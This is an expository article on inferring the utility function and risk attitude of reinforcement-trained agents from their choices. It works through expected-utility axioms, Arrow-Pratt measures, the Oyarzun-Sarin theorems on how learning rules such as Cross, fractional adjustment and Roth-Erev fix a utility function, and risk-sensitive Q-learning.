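# Inferring the utility function and risk attitude of a reinforcement-trained agent from its choices

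## What it means for a trained agent to have a utility function

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, the training process scores the result with a number, and the agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that scored well. After enough training, its choices often settle into a pattern, and where the results are uncertain, that pattern can look like how a person weighs gambles. Economists summarise such behaviour with a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome so that the agent picks the option with the highest average number. They have long inferred this function from people's choices. Inferring it for a trained agent is more complicated because the training process itself can change the function's shape.

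Suppose an engineer offers two agents, both trained on the same payoffs, a choice between a sure 2 points and an even chance of 1 or 4. The gamble pays 2.5 on average, but only one agent takes it. The agent that chose the sure 2 may be averse to risk in points. Its training process may instead have converted points into scores in some odd way, or it may not have learned yet how often the 4 comes up. These explanations are easy to confuse, so the terms need precise definitions.

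### Payoff, reward and utility

A payoff is the measurable outcome of an action, such as money or points, before any transformation. The environment is the set of available actions and the payoff distribution of each. The reward is the number that the training process feeds to the learning rule. The learning rule is the formula that turns the agent's current state, its action and the resulting payoff into new choice probabilities. Training produces a policy, which is the agent's rule for choosing actions, usually a probability for each action in each situation.

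Reward and payoff often coincide, but they don't have to. Suppose an agent chooses between a sure payoff of 2 and an even chance of 1 or 4, and the training code caps every reward at 2. The gamble's average reward is then 1.5, so an agent that simply maximises average reward will take the sure 2. To an engineer who looks only at the payoffs, it will look as if the agent is accepting a lower average payoff to avoid risk.

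From here on, a utility function is a function u on payoffs such that the agent chooses as if it maximised the expected value of u. For the agent with capped rewards, u(x) is the smaller of x and 2. Payoffs and rewards are recorded in a log file, but we have to infer the utility function from the agent's choices.

In *Learning and Risk Aversion*, a mathematical study of how learning shapes behaviour towards risk, Oyarzun and Sarin (2011) take outcomes to be money, not utility, and call this assumption crucial to interpreting every result they prove. This matters because an agent that maximises expected utility is by construction risk-neutral in utility, so treating payoffs as utilities assumes the agent's risk attitude in advance.

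### When a utility function exists

Only some patterns of choice fit a utility function. In the 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern worked out which ones do. Their theorem rests on four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities over a finite set of outcomes. A sure payoff counts as a lottery with only one possible outcome.

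- Completeness: of any two lotteries, the agent finds at least one to be at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if M is at least as good as L, and N at least as good as M, then N is at least as good as L.
- Continuity: if the agent ranks L below M and M below N, some probability p strictly between 0 and 1 makes it indifferent between M and a lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.
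- Independence: M is at least as good as L exactly when "M with probability p, otherwise N" is at least as good as "L with probability p, otherwise N", for any N and any p above 0.

Stefánsson's *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* lists one more condition, which most presentations leave implicit. Two lotteries that give each outcome the same final probability are equally good, however many stages of chance they involve. Under this condition, the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability.

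The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. We set u(1) = 0 and u(4) = 1, then find the chance of getting 4 rather than 1 that the agent considers exactly as good as a sure 2. That chance is u(2). For a risk-neutral agent it is 1/3, because 2 is a third of the way from 1 to 4. The engineer tested only one chance, 1/2. The agent that took the sure 2 therefore has a u(2) of at least 1/2, well above the neutral value, so it is risk-averse over this range. The agent that took the gamble has a u(2) of at most 1/2, which doesn't settle its risk attitude. If its u(2) were 0.4, it would be mildly risk-averse and would still gamble, because the gamble's average outcome of 2.5 is higher than the sure 2.

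The 0 and the 1 were arbitrary. Any function v = a + ku, with k positive, produces the same choices as u, and by the theorem no other function does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Decision Theory* gives an example in which v = 4u + 1 turns utilities of 0, 3/4 and 1 into 1, 4 and 5, leaving the middle option three quarters of the way between the other two. It is therefore meaningless to say that an agent gets twice as much utility from a payoff of 4 as from a payoff of 2, or to compare one agent's utility with another's. Ratios of utility differences stay the same, so it is meaningful to ask whether the agent gains more utility going from 1 to 2 than from 2 to 4. A nonlinear transformation can change which gambles the agent prefers. For example, ln x and x rank sure payoffs identically but rank some gambles differently, so only choices involving risk can distinguish them.

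In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known example of preferences that no utility function can represent. In the version that *Decision Theory* gives, many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a lottery with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Under expected utility, the first preference requires 0.34·u(2400) to exceed 0.33·u(2500) + 0.01·u(0), and the second requires the reverse. No u satisfies both conditions, because the pair of choices violates independence. A trained agent that chose this way would have no utility function, however well its individual choices could be predicted.

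The completeness axiom is easy to satisfy if preference just means choice, as *Decision Theory* points out, because an agent always chooses something. But the theorem also requires preferences over every mixture of the lotteries, and a policy trained on two actions provides only one comparison. To get more, the engineer has to retrain the agent from scratch on further gambles or use an agent that takes gambles as input. A policy is also usually random, so "prefers" has to mean something like "chooses more often", which is already an approximation.

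### Measuring the attitude to risk

The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure payoff that the agent finds exactly as good as the gamble, so the utility of that payoff equals the gamble's expected utility. If u(x) = ln x, an even chance of 1 or 4 has expected utility (ln 1 + ln 4)/2 = ln 2, so its certainty equivalent is 2. The risk premium is the mean payoff minus the certainty equivalent, here 2.5 − 2 = 0.5, and it measures how much average payoff the agent will give up to avoid the risk.

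An agent is risk-averse when it prefers receiving a gamble's mean payoff for certain to taking the gamble. If the agent maximises expected utility, this means its utility function u is concave, so each extra point adds less utility than the one before. A linear u makes the agent risk-neutral, and a convex u makes it risk-seeking. An agent's risk attitude can also vary with the size of the payoff, as when u is convex over small payoffs and concave over large ones.

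The Arrow-Pratt coefficient of absolute risk aversion, −u''(x)/u'(x), measures how strongly an agent avoids risk. The second derivative is divided by the slope because multiplying u by 10 also multiplies u'' by 10 but changes no choice. The coefficient is named after the economist Kenneth Arrow and Pratt, whose 1964 paper *Risk Aversion in the Small and in the Large* relates this local measure to the premium an agent would pay to avoid a given risk. Here is how six utility functions treat the engineer's question.

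| Utility function | Certainty equivalent of an even chance of 1 or 4 | Arrow-Pratt coefficient at 2 | Choice against a sure 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x² | 2.92 | −0.5 | gamble |
| x | 2.5 | 0 | gamble |
| √x | 2.25 | 0.25 | gamble |
| ln x | 2 | 0.5 | indifferent |
| −exp(−x) | 1.64 | 1 | sure 2 |
| −1/x | 1.6 | 1 | sure 2 |

The last two functions have the same coefficient at 2 but give the gamble different certainty equivalents, because the coefficient describes a function at only one payoff. For −exp(−x) it is 1 at every payoff. This function has constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), as does every function of the form u(x) = −exp(−bx), where b is the coefficient. Within that family, the agent takes the sure 2 when b exceeds about 0.48. For −1/x the coefficient is 2/x, which shrinks as payoffs grow, while x times the coefficient stays at 2. This is constant relative risk aversion (CRRA),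 and ln x and √x belong to the same family, with values of 1 and 1/2.

The two agents choose differently if we add 10 to every payoff, so that the choice is between a sure 12 and an even chance of 11 or 14. Shifting all payoffs by the same amount never changes a CARA agent's choice, so the −exp(−x) agent still takes the sure option. The −1/x agent now values the gamble at 12.32 and takes it.

The textbook section *13.4 Risk Aversion* expands u around the mean to show that, for small risks, the risk premium is roughly half the Arrow-Pratt coefficient times the variance. With u(x) = −exp(−x) and an even chance of 2.4 or 2.6, this formula gives 0.005, which is almost exactly right. For the even chance of 1 or 4, it gives 1.125, but the true premium is 0.86. Gambles offered to trained agents are often as large as the second one, so it is safer to compute the certainty equivalent directly.

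Some comparisons don't depend on the exact shape of u. One gamble first-order stochastically dominates another if it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every threshold, and a higher chance for some. An even chance of 2 or 4 dominates an even chance of 1 or 4, so every agent with an increasing u prefers it. Second-order dominance, which Oyarzun and Sarin use for gambles with equal means, holds when every risk-averse agent prefers one gamble to the other. An even chance of 2 or 3 second-order dominates an even chance of 1 or 4 because both average 2.5 and the payoffs of 1 and 4 lie further apart. (With u(x) = ln x, the certainty equivalents are 2.45 and 2.) Neither kind of dominance holds between a sure 2 and an even chance of 1 or 4. The sure option has the better worst case and the gamble has the better mean, so the choice depends on how sharply u bends.

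This account explains risk attitudes entirely by the curvature of u, which has extreme implications for large bets. Stefánsson reports a theorem by the economist Matthew Rabin: an expected-utility maximiser who, at every level of wealth, turns down an even chance of winning $105 or losing $100 must also turn down an even chance of losing $2,000 or winning any amount. In the CARA family, for example, an agent refuses the small bet only if b is at least about 0.00048. If utility is scaled so that keeping current wealth is worth −1, then at that b the $2,000 loss, with probability one half, contributes about −1.3. Since CARA utility never rises above zero, no prize can make up the difference. Rabin thought this an absurd description of people. An agent trained by reinforcement might behave this way, or its caution about small stakes might come from something other than a curved utility function,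 in which case a fit to small gambles will badly mispredict its choices over large ones.

### The "as if" reading

The theorem shows that if an agent's choices satisfy the axioms, a function u exists that reproduces them. Stefánsson says that such preferences can be "represented as" maximising expected utility, but does not claim that u matches anything the agent recognises. The proof does not require the agent to multiply a utility by a probability.

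A trained agent can choose as if it were maximising expected utility without computing a utility function. Oyarzun and Sarin study learners that know only which actions are available. These learners have no beliefs about payoff distributions and need no utility function; after each payoff they adjust their choice probabilities. Under certain learning rules, and with small enough adjustments, they have a high probability of ending up with the choices a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser would make if it knew the distributions. Other learning rules lead to choices that match other utility functions. The learners' risk aversion is real in the sense that it shows in their choices, though no step of the learning process computes it.

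A long-standing objection is that expected utility theory describes a dislike of risk as if it were a declining value of money. Suppose two people both insist that each extra pound matters to them as much as the last. One accepts an even bet to win or lose £100, and the other refuses because she hates gambling. The theory has to give the second person a concave u. Economists have traditionally replied that the theory only aims to represent and predict choices. Several philosophers find this inadequate, since people often want to say that someone chose an option because it had the highest expected utility, and a function that only represents choices can't explain them.

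The economists' reply is enough for an engineer who only wants to predict what an agent will do with a new gamble, since that requires a u that fits but no explanation of why it is curved. Claims about what the agent is trying to achieve need more than a good fit, and whether anything inside the agent corresponds to u is a separate empirical question. The representation also has limited scope. Oyarzun and Sarin state that their results have no implications for choices between known payoff distributions. An agent that learned by pulling levers may act on one utility function when pulling them and on a different one, or none, when someone tells it the odds in advance.

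### The order of work

It makes sense to begin with the training process. Given the learning rule and the way payoffs became rewards, one can often derive which utility function the agent should end up with, sometimes down to the value of b. The agent's choices can then test that prediction. The next step is to offer the agent gambles on which rival utility functions predict different choices, and to fit a curve to its answers. Other explanations may still account for those answers, such as a cap on rewards, randomness in the policy, or the agent having met the 4 too rarely in training to learn its worth, and each needs its own check. Finally, the fitted function has to predict choices that were not used in the fitting, because a handful of choices will nearly always fit some utility function. For example, the answer to the engineer's single question fits every u for which u(2) is on the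 correct side of one half.

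## How a learning rule fixes the utility an agent ends up maximising

Two agents can train on the same payoffs, with rewards equal to those payoffs, and give opposite answers to the engineer's question because their learning rules move the choice probabilities by different amounts after each payoff. If a payoff of 4 moves them only slightly further than a payoff of 2, the gamble's 4s can't make up for its 1s, and the agent learns to take the sure 2. Oyarzun and Sarin prove theorems that make this exact. For a broad family of rules, an engineer can read the agent's utility function off the update formula before running any choice test.

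### The model and the simplest rule

Their agent chooses repeatedly from a finite list of actions, each with a fixed payoff distribution over a bounded range. In each round it picks an action at random according to its current probabilities and sees that action's payoff, but not the payoffs the other actions would have given. The learning rule then updates the probabilities. A choice has no effect on the payoffs available in later rounds, so the agent doesn't need to plan ahead. The rules can be written in one line, unlike the deep-learning algorithms that come later.

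The economist John Cross proposed the simplest of them in 1973. It needs payoffs between 0 and 1, so we divide the engineer's payoffs by 4. After a payoff x, the rule multiplies the probability of every unchosen action by 1 − x and gives the freed probability to the chosen action. Suppose the agent starts with probability 1/2 on each option. If it picks the sure 2, x is 0.5 and the probability of the sure option rises to 0.75. If it picks the gamble, the gamble's probability rises to 0.625 after a payoff of 1 and to 1 after a payoff of 4. On average, the gamble's probability rises from 0.5 to about 0.531. The expected change in a probability is called its drift. Drift leaves out luck, which matters a great deal, but it shows which risk attitude a rule favours.

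### Which rules drift towards safe actions

Let p(A) be the probability that the agent picks action A in the current round, and let L(A | B, x) be the probability that it picks A in the next round after picking B and receiving payoff x. Under the Cross rule, L(A | B, x) = p(A)(1 − x) whenever A and B differ.

Oyarzun and Sarin call a rule impartial if no action gains or loses probability on average when all actions have the same payoff distribution. They show that a rule is impartial exactly when, for every action A and every payoff x, the average of L(A | B, x) over all actions B, weighted by p(B), equals p(A). This condition is necessary because every action might pay x for certain. It is sufficient because averaging the equation over any payoff distribution the actions share still gives p(A). The Cross rule satisfies the condition because A gains (1 − p(A))x with probability p(A) and loses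 p(A)x with probability 1 − p(A), so its average change is zero.

For an impartial rule, the equation lets us eliminate L(A | A, x) from the drift. With two actions, this leaves

drift of A = p(B) × ( E[L(A | B, y)] − E[L(A | B, x)] ),

where y is a random payoff from B and x is a random payoff from A. With more actions, the drift is a sum of such terms, one for each B other than A. Only one function of the payoff appears in each term, namely the response of A's probability to a payoff from B. The formula averages that function over the payoffs of both actions, and A gains if the average over its own payoffs is lower.

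Their Proposition 1 follows quickly from this formula. A rule is monotonically risk-averse if, in every environment where some actions second-order stochastically dominate all the others, the combined probability of those safest actions never falls on average. By the proposition, a rule has this property exactly when it is impartial and L(A | B, x) is a convex function of x for every unchosen action A. A convex function has a higher mean over a riskier distribution, so if A is the safest action, every bracket in its drift is zero or positive. Conversely, if L(A | B, x) isn't convex, its mean over some gamble between two payoffs is lower than its value at the gamble's average payoff. If B's payoff is that gamble and A's is always the gamble's average, A loses probability on average although it is the safer action. Impartiality is also necessary, because a rule that favoured A among identical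 actions would still favour it after a tiny increase in the spread of A's payoffs made it the riskiest action.

If L(A | B, x) is concave instead, the rule is monotonically risk-seeking, and if it is a straight line, the rule is risk-neutral. Proposition 2 gives a parallel result for first-order dominance. An impartial rule drifts towards dominant actions in every environment if and only if the probability of each unchosen action never rises with the payoff.

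A learning rule isn't necessarily risk-averse just because the probability of the chosen action is a concave function of the payoff. Every monotonically risk-averse rule has this feature, because probabilities sum to one, but Oyarzun and Sarin point out that the feature alone doesn't generally lead an agent to the safest action, however slowly it learns. Simulations on a handful of gambles can also mislead. In earlier simulations, several learning models chose the riskless option more often when payoffs were gains. For those models that aren't monotonically risk-averse, Proposition 1 implies that this preference for safety disappears for some other pairs of safe and risky distributions.

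Börgers, Morales and Sarin (2004) had already found straight-line responses in *Expedient and Monotone Learning Rules*, while working on a different problem. They studied rules that improve an agent's performance from one round to the next. A monotone rule raises the probability of the actions with the highest expected payoff, and an absolutely expedient rule raises the agent's expected payoff, in both cases on average and in every environment. Both kinds of rule are unbiased, which means that no action's probability changes on average when all actions have the same mean payoff. They showed that an unbiased rule must change the probability of an unchosen action A from p(A) to p(A)(1 − c − dx), where c and d can depend on the state and the pair of actions but not on the payoff x.

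Impartiality requires no movement only when the whole distributions are the same, so it is a much weaker condition than unbiasedness. Oyarzun and Sarin prove that the unbiased rules are exactly the monotonically risk-neutral ones. Not every unbiased rule is monotone, since a rule that never changes any probability is unbiased but improves nothing. *A note on absolutely expedient learning rules* (Oyarzun, 2014) later characterised the absolutely expedient rules completely. A designer who wants a guarantee that the agent's expected payoff will improve in every environment cannot also give the agent a risk attitude. A rule that responds to the spread of payoffs as well as the mean will, in some environment, move probability away from a risky action whose mean is slightly higher.

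### Reading the utility function off the update

Suppose that a rule is impartial and that L(A | B, x) = c − d·u(x) for some function u and some positive d. Substituting this into the drift formula gives

drift of A = p(B) × d × ( E[u(x)] − E[u(y)] ).

In every state, the action with the higher expected utility gains probability on average. The values of c and d can vary with the state, because they affect only how fast the probability changes.

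This also shows how to build an agent with any continuous utility function u on the range of possible payoffs. The function is rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, and u(x) replaces x in the Cross rule. Under this generalised Cross rule, each unchosen action's probability is multiplied by 1 − u(x), and the drift is towards actions with higher expected u(x). The function needn't be concave or even increasing. With a decreasing u, the agent would learn to prefer the lowest payoffs.

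Two rules from the psychology and economics of learning are special cases. James March simulated one of them in 1996 under the name fractional adjustment. It applies to two actions and to payoffs of zero or more. Each point of payoff removes a fraction a of the unchosen action's remaining probability, so a payoff of x multiplies that probability by (1 − a)^x, which equals exp(−bx) with b = ln(1/(1 − a)). The unchosen action's new probability is p(A)·exp(−bx), which has the form c − d·u(x) with c = 0, d = p(A) and u(x) = −exp(−bx). This u is the CARA function, and its coefficient of risk aversion is b, which the learning parameter a determines.

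The other comes from the economists Alvin Roth and Ido Erev. The agent keeps a positive number for each action, called its attraction, and picks actions with probabilities proportional to their attractions. When a chosen action yields a payoff x, its attraction grows by x. Oyarzun and Sarin modify the rule by rescaling all attractions after each round to sum to a fixed total S, and they assume that payoffs are positive. An unchosen action keeps its attraction while the total rises to S + x before rescaling, so its probability is multiplied by S/(S + x). The utility function is therefore u(x) = −1/(S + x), with an Arrow-Pratt coefficient of 2/(S + x). As S approaches 0, the utility function approaches −1/x, the CRRA function with coefficient 2.

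Here is what these rules do with the engineer's choice between a sure 2 and an even chance of 1 or 4.

| Learning rule | Factor for the unchosen option after payoff x | Utility function | Certainty equivalent of the gamble | Favoured option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross, payoffs divided by 4 | 1 − x/4 | x | 2.5 | gamble |
| Fractional adjustment, a = 0.5 | 0.5^x | −exp(−0.69x) | 1.83 | sure 2 |
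| Fractional adjustment, a = 0.1 | 0.9^x | −exp(−0.11x) | 2.38 | gamble |
| Roth-Erev, attractions sum to 1 | 1/(1 + x) | −1/(1 + x) | 1.86 | sure 2 |
| Roth-Erev, attractions sum to 10 | 10/(10 + x) | −1/(10 + x) | 2.32 | gamble |

The row for a = 0.5 is easy to check by hand. Payoffs of 1, 2 and 4 cut the unchosen option's probability to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16 of its previous value. Choosing the gamble cuts the sure option's probability to an average of (1/2 + 1/16)/2, or about 28%, of its previous value, while choosing the sure option cuts the gamble's to 25%. The agent therefore ends up favouring the sure option, even though the gamble pays more on average. The certainty equivalent is 1.83, because a sure payoff of that size would also cut the gamble's probability to 28%.

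The agent's preference between the two options reverses when a passes about 0.38 or when S passes 2. Both parameters look like learning rates, since a smaller a or a larger S makes each payoff change the probabilities less. Lowering a from 0.5 to 0.1 to make training steadier will also turn an agent that takes the sure 2 into one that gambles. For small a, b is close to a, so halving a roughly halves the risk aversion.

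The CARA result covers gains only. March used a separate formula for losses, and Oyarzun and Sarin show that this formula isn't impartial. Suppose two actions both lose 1 point every time, a is 0.5, and the agent currently picks one of them with probability 0.8. After one round, that probability falls to 0.5 on average, even though neither action is better. The theorems give no utility function for such a rule, so the coefficient b that fits the agent's choices over gains doesn't predict its choices over losses.

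### Why learning has to be slow

So far the agent only tends to move towards its preferred action, and whether it gets there depends on luck. Under the plain Cross rule, a single payoff of 4 raises the gamble's probability to 1, and the agent never picks the sure option again. If the agent instead starts at 1/2 and happens to pick the sure 2, the gamble's probability halves, and it halves again each time the agent repeats that choice. The chance that the agent picks the sure 2 in every round forever is 1/2 × 3/4 × 7/8 × …, or about 29%. This agent would permanently look risk-averse, even though its rule is risk-neutral. Impartial rules can't correct this, because once an action's probability reaches zero, no payoff from the other actions can raise it.

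*Convergence in Models with Bounded Expected Relative Hazard Rates* (Oyarzun and Ruf, 2012) shows that the problem is general. In its example, two options either succeed or fail, and each success raises the probability of choosing that option again by a fixed share of the remaining distance to 1. The expected change in probability always favours the option that succeeds more often, but the agent still has a positive probability of choosing the worse one forever.

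The remedy is to take smaller steps. Oyarzun and Sarin define a slow version of a rule by multiplying every change in probability by the same θ between 0 and 1. The utility function stays the same because θ scales each step equally, whatever the payoff. Changing March's a does alter the utility function, because a is part of the curve's formula. With θ = 0.1, the chance that the Cross agent never tries the gamble drops from 29% to less than one in 100,000, though the agent can still settle on the sure option after trying the gamble a few times.

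Lemma 6 is the general result. Suppose an impartial rule has L(A | B, x) = c − d·u(x) in every state and meets the non-shrinking condition described below. Then, for any chance of failure the engineer will tolerate, a slow enough version of the rule will settle on an action that maximises expected u with at most that chance of failure. The agent only needs to start with a positive probability of picking such an action. By Proposition 5, a rule satisfying these conditions exists for every continuous u, and the generalised Cross rule is one.

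The non-shrinking condition stops the drift from fading while the agent is still undecided. Suppose we replace B's payoffs with a distribution that has higher expected utility. Picking B should then leave A with less probability, on average, than it would have under the original payoffs. The condition requires this difference, as a proportion of p(A), to stay above some positive number in all states where the agent might pick either action. Under the generalised Cross rule, this proportion equals the difference in expected utility, which doesn't depend on the state.

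Let P be the probability of the preferred action. The non-shrinking condition ensures that the expected increase in P each round is at least δP(1 − P) for some positive constant δ. Since P can't exceed 1, these expected increases add up to no more than 1 over all rounds, which is possible only if P(1 − P) tends to zero. P therefore converges to either 1 or 0.

The second step bounds the chance that P ends at 0. Oyarzun and Sarin use a concave function of P for this, and Oyarzun and Ruf give a version that is easier to follow. They prove that the quantity exp(−δP/θ), for δ no greater than 1, never rises on average from one round to the next. At the end of learning, this quantity equals 1 if the agent has settled on the wrong action and is positive otherwise. The chance of settling on the wrong action is therefore at most the quantity's starting value, exp(−δP₀/θ), where P₀ is the initial probability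 of the preferred action. This bound falls to zero as θ shrinks.

For the Cross agent, the two options have expected utilities of 0.625 and 0.5, so δ is 0.125. If P starts at 1/2, the bound reaches 1% when θ is about 0.0136, and the drift then takes about 2,700 rounds to move P to 99%. If the sure payoff were 2.4, the options would be almost equally good. The gap would be five times smaller, θ would also have to be five times smaller, and the drift would take 25 times as long, about 68,000 rounds. The bound is conservative, so the true requirement may be less strict. The pattern still matters for planning choice tests, because an agent's settled choices are least reliable for options close to indifference, and those are the options that determine a certainty equivalent.

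The right θ depends on the payoff distributions, which the agent doesn't know and the engineer may not know either. Oyarzun and Ruf show how to avoid choosing θ. If the rule multiplies its changes by 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the next, then 1/4 and so on, the agent settles on the preferred action with probability 1 in any environment with a positive δ. But this guarantee holds only in the limit. With the Cross agent's δ of 0.125, the drift under these shrinking steps would take around 10^16 rounds to raise P from 1/2 to 99%.

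All these results give sufficient conditions. Oyarzun and Sarin leave open whether learning has to be slow, although they note that earlier work on simpler models with two possible outcomes found upper limits below 1 on how often fast learners succeed.

### When the risk aversion wears off

The original Roth-Erev rule, without the rescaling, is an example of what can happen when the non-shrinking condition fails. Its attractions accumulate, so their total grows with every payoff. In any single round, the rule behaves like the fixed-sum version with S equal to the current total. It is therefore monotonically risk-averse in every state, and each update, examined individually, implies a concave utility function.

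But as S grows, the coefficient of risk aversion, 2/(S + x), falls towards zero and the utility function becomes closer to linear. If the engineer's agent starts with a total attraction of 1, its first update favours the sure 2. After two rounds the total exceeds 2, and the drift favours the gamble from then on. Hopkins and Posch (2003) prove in *Attainability of Boundary Points under Reinforcement Learning* that the original rule has zero probability of settling on an action with less than the highest expected payoff, so in the long run it produces a risk-neutral agent. If S is fixed at 1 and learning is slow enough, the same rule very probably produces an agent that takes the sure 2.

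Hopkins and Posch also warn against reasoning from the drift alone. They discuss a variant by the economist Brian Arthur, which rescales the attractions so that their total grows by a fixed amount C each round. Its drift points in the same direction as the original rule's, and its steps also shrink over time. But when the choice is between a sure 2 and a sure 1, and C is below 1, the agent can settle permanently on the 1 because its early steps are so large. Several published proofs for rules of this kind relied on general theorems about drift that don't apply when an action's probability approaches zero, although Hopkins and Posch found the conclusions essentially correct.

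### One utility function, many training processes

An engineer who knows the learning rule and the reward can work out u. Inferring the training process from u is much harder, because many processes lead to the same u.

Some of them don't resemble the Cross rule at all. Oyarzun and Sarin describe belief-based rules, in which the agent keeps a running average of u(x) for each action and picks each action with probability proportional to that average raised to a power ρ. These rules aren't impartial. If two actions both pay the same sure amount but one has a low starting value, its average climbs, and probability flows to it for no good reason. In the long run this washes out. The averages approach the true expected utilities, and as ρ grows, the agent picks the action with the highest one almost every time. With u(x) = x and the engineer's options, the averages approach 2 and 2.5, so the agent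 ends up gambling 56% of the time if ρ is 1 and 90% of the time if ρ is 10. At very high ρ, its settled choices match those of a slow Cross agent, although one agent stores estimates of what each action is worth and the other stores only probabilities. (The match requires enough samples of every action, and *Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (2022) shows how a sampling bias can make a learner of averages look risk-averse.)

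The reward is the other source of ambiguity. The formulas above put the payoff x directly into the learning rule, but the training code may first convert it into a reward r(x). If g is the utility function the rule would produce from unconverted payoffs, the agent ends up with u(x) = g(r(x)). We can infer this composite from the agent's choices, but not how much of its curvature came from the reward and how much from the rule.

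Take the agent with u(x) = −exp(−0.69x), which prefers the sure 2. At least three training set-ups produce it.

| Learning rule | Reward function | Rewards for payoffs of 1, 2 and 4 | Shape of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional adjustment, a = 0.5 | x | 1, 2, 4 | linear |
| Cross | 1 − 0.5^x | 0.5, 0.75, 0.9375 | concave |
| Roth-Erev, attractions sum to 1 | 2^x − 1 | 1, 3, 15 | convex |

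In all three agents, payoffs of 1, 2 and 4 reduce the unchosen option's probability to 1/2, 1/4 and 1/16 of its previous value, respectively. Given the same starting probabilities and the same luck, the agents have identical choice probabilities in every round of training. No choice test or complete history of their payoffs and choice probabilities can distinguish them. To tell them apart, the engineer needs the training code, or a log of the rewards to compare with the individual updates.

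In the Roth-Erev set-up, the agent learns to choose a sure reward of 3 over a gamble with an average reward of 8. Anyone who assumed that the agent maximises average reward would infer from its choices that the reward function is concave.

The origin of the curvature doesn't affect predictions as long as the training process stays the same, but it does when someone changes one part of the process and keeps the other.

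Suppose the engineer wants a risk-neutral agent, blames the reward for the caution, and retrains with the reward equal to the payoff. The Cross agent becomes risk-neutral and takes the gamble. The fractional adjustment agent doesn't change, because its reward already equalled the payoff. The Roth-Erev agent still takes the sure 2, but its utility function is now −1/(1 + x) instead of the CARA function, so it will respond differently to other gambles. To make the fractional adjustment agent with a = 0.5 risk-neutral, the engineer would need a convex reward, such as r(x) = −log₂(1 − x/5), which gives rewards of about 0.32, 0.74 and 2.32 for payoffs of 1, 2 and 4.

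Even a change of units can alter the agent's risk attitude. Under fractional adjustment with a = 0.1, the agent gambles, but if the engineer multiplies every reward by 5, b rises from 0.11 to 0.53 and the agent takes the sure 2. Adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference under that rule. Under Roth-Erev with a fixed sum, adding a constant has the same effect on u as increasing S by that amount, so an extra 10 points per round turns the cautious agent with S = 1 into a gambler. Of the three rules, only the Cross rule leaves the agent's preferences unchanged in both cases, provided the rewards stay between 0 and 1.

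## What current training algorithms maximise

Engineers now rarely train agents with rules as simple as the Cross rule. Some algorithms estimate the value of each action and mostly choose the action with the highest estimate. Others adjust the parameters of a neural network in whichever direction raises some average over the agent's experience. The quantity that training maximises is called the objective. We can use it, as we used drift for the simpler rules, to tell which gambles a fully trained agent will take. The standard objective is average reward, which makes the agent risk-neutral in reward. Several algorithms maximise something else, and some of their objectives don't correspond to any utility function over payoffs. In the examples below, the reward equals the payoff.

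### Learning more from bad surprises

Q-learning is the best-known algorithm that stores estimates. When a choice affects only its own payoff, the agent keeps one number Q for each action. After a payoff x, it computes the prediction error x − Q and adds a small fraction α of that error to Q. Q stops drifting when the errors average zero, which happens when Q equals the mean payoff. A gamble with an even chance of paying 1 or 4 has a mean payoff of 2.5, so the agent prefers it to a sure 2.

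Risk-sensitive Q-learning applies a function f to the error first:

Q ← Q + α·f(x − Q).

Shen, Tobia and colleagues analyse this rule for a wide range of functions f in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2014). They credit one simple choice of f to Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier (2002), who proposed multiplying the error by 1 − κ when the outcome is better than expected and by 1 + κ when it is worse, with κ between −1 and 1. With κ = 0.5, the multipliers are 0.5 and 1.5.

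Q now settles around the value m for which E[f(X − m)] = 0, where X is the option's random payoff. For the engineer's gamble, payoffs of 4 raise Q in proportion to ½ × 0.5 × (4 − m), and payoffs of 1 lower it in proportion to ½ × 1.5 × (m − 1). These two effects are equal at m = 1.75, so the agent chooses the certain payoff of 2, although the gamble pays 2.5 on average.

Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to these balance points with probability 1 if the slope of f stays between two positive numbers and the agent keeps trying every action. The step size α must also shrink, but slowly enough that its sum over all updates is infinite while the sum of its squares is finite. Setting α to 1/n on the nth try of an action meets this step-size condition.

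### Why no utility function fits

When choosing between a sure payoff and a gamble on 1 and 4, this agent behaves like an ordinary risk-averse expected-utility maximiser. If the engineer again sets u(1) = 0 and u(4) = 1 and measures the utility of a sure m from these choices, the balance condition gives u(m) = 3(m − 1)/(2m + 1). This function is smooth and concave, with u(2) = 0.6, and it correctly predicts every choice of this kind.

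It fails on other gambles. The agent is indifferent between the even chance of 1 or 4 and a sure 1.75. By the independence axiom, it should stay indifferent if we mix each option half-and-half with a sure 4.

| Option | Possible payoffs | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 1 or 4, even chance | 1.75 |
| Sure payoff | 1.75 | 1.75 |
| Gamble mixed with a sure 4 | 1 (25%) or 4 (75%) | 2.5 |
| Sure 1.75 mixed with a sure 4 | 1.75 (50%) or 4 (50%) | 2.31 |

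The two mixtures have different values, so no utility function represents this agent. The weight of a payoff depends on whether it lies above or below the value of the option. When 1.75 is the only payoff, it equals the option's value and gets no extra weight. Mixed with 4s, it falls below the option's value and gets a weight of 1.5. It comes up half the time in that mixture, whereas the 1 in the other mixture comes up only a quarter of the time.

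The engineer would wrongly expect the agent to prefer an even chance of 1.75 or 4 to a sure 2.4, based on the fitted function. Under that function, the gamble is worth 2.5, but the agent values it at 2.31 and takes the 2.4.

Economists had described such preferences before anyone derived them from a learning rule. Beggs (2015), in *Reference Points and Learning*, shows that the balance point m is what statisticians call an expectile, and that it equals the certainty equivalent in Faruk Gul's theory of disappointment aversion when utility is linear. Adding 10 to every payoff raises m by 10, as it would raise the certainty equivalent of a CARA agent. Multiplying every payoff by 10 multiplies m by 10, as it would multiply the certainty equivalent of a CRRA agent. An expected-utility maximiser can show both patterns only if it is risk-neutral.

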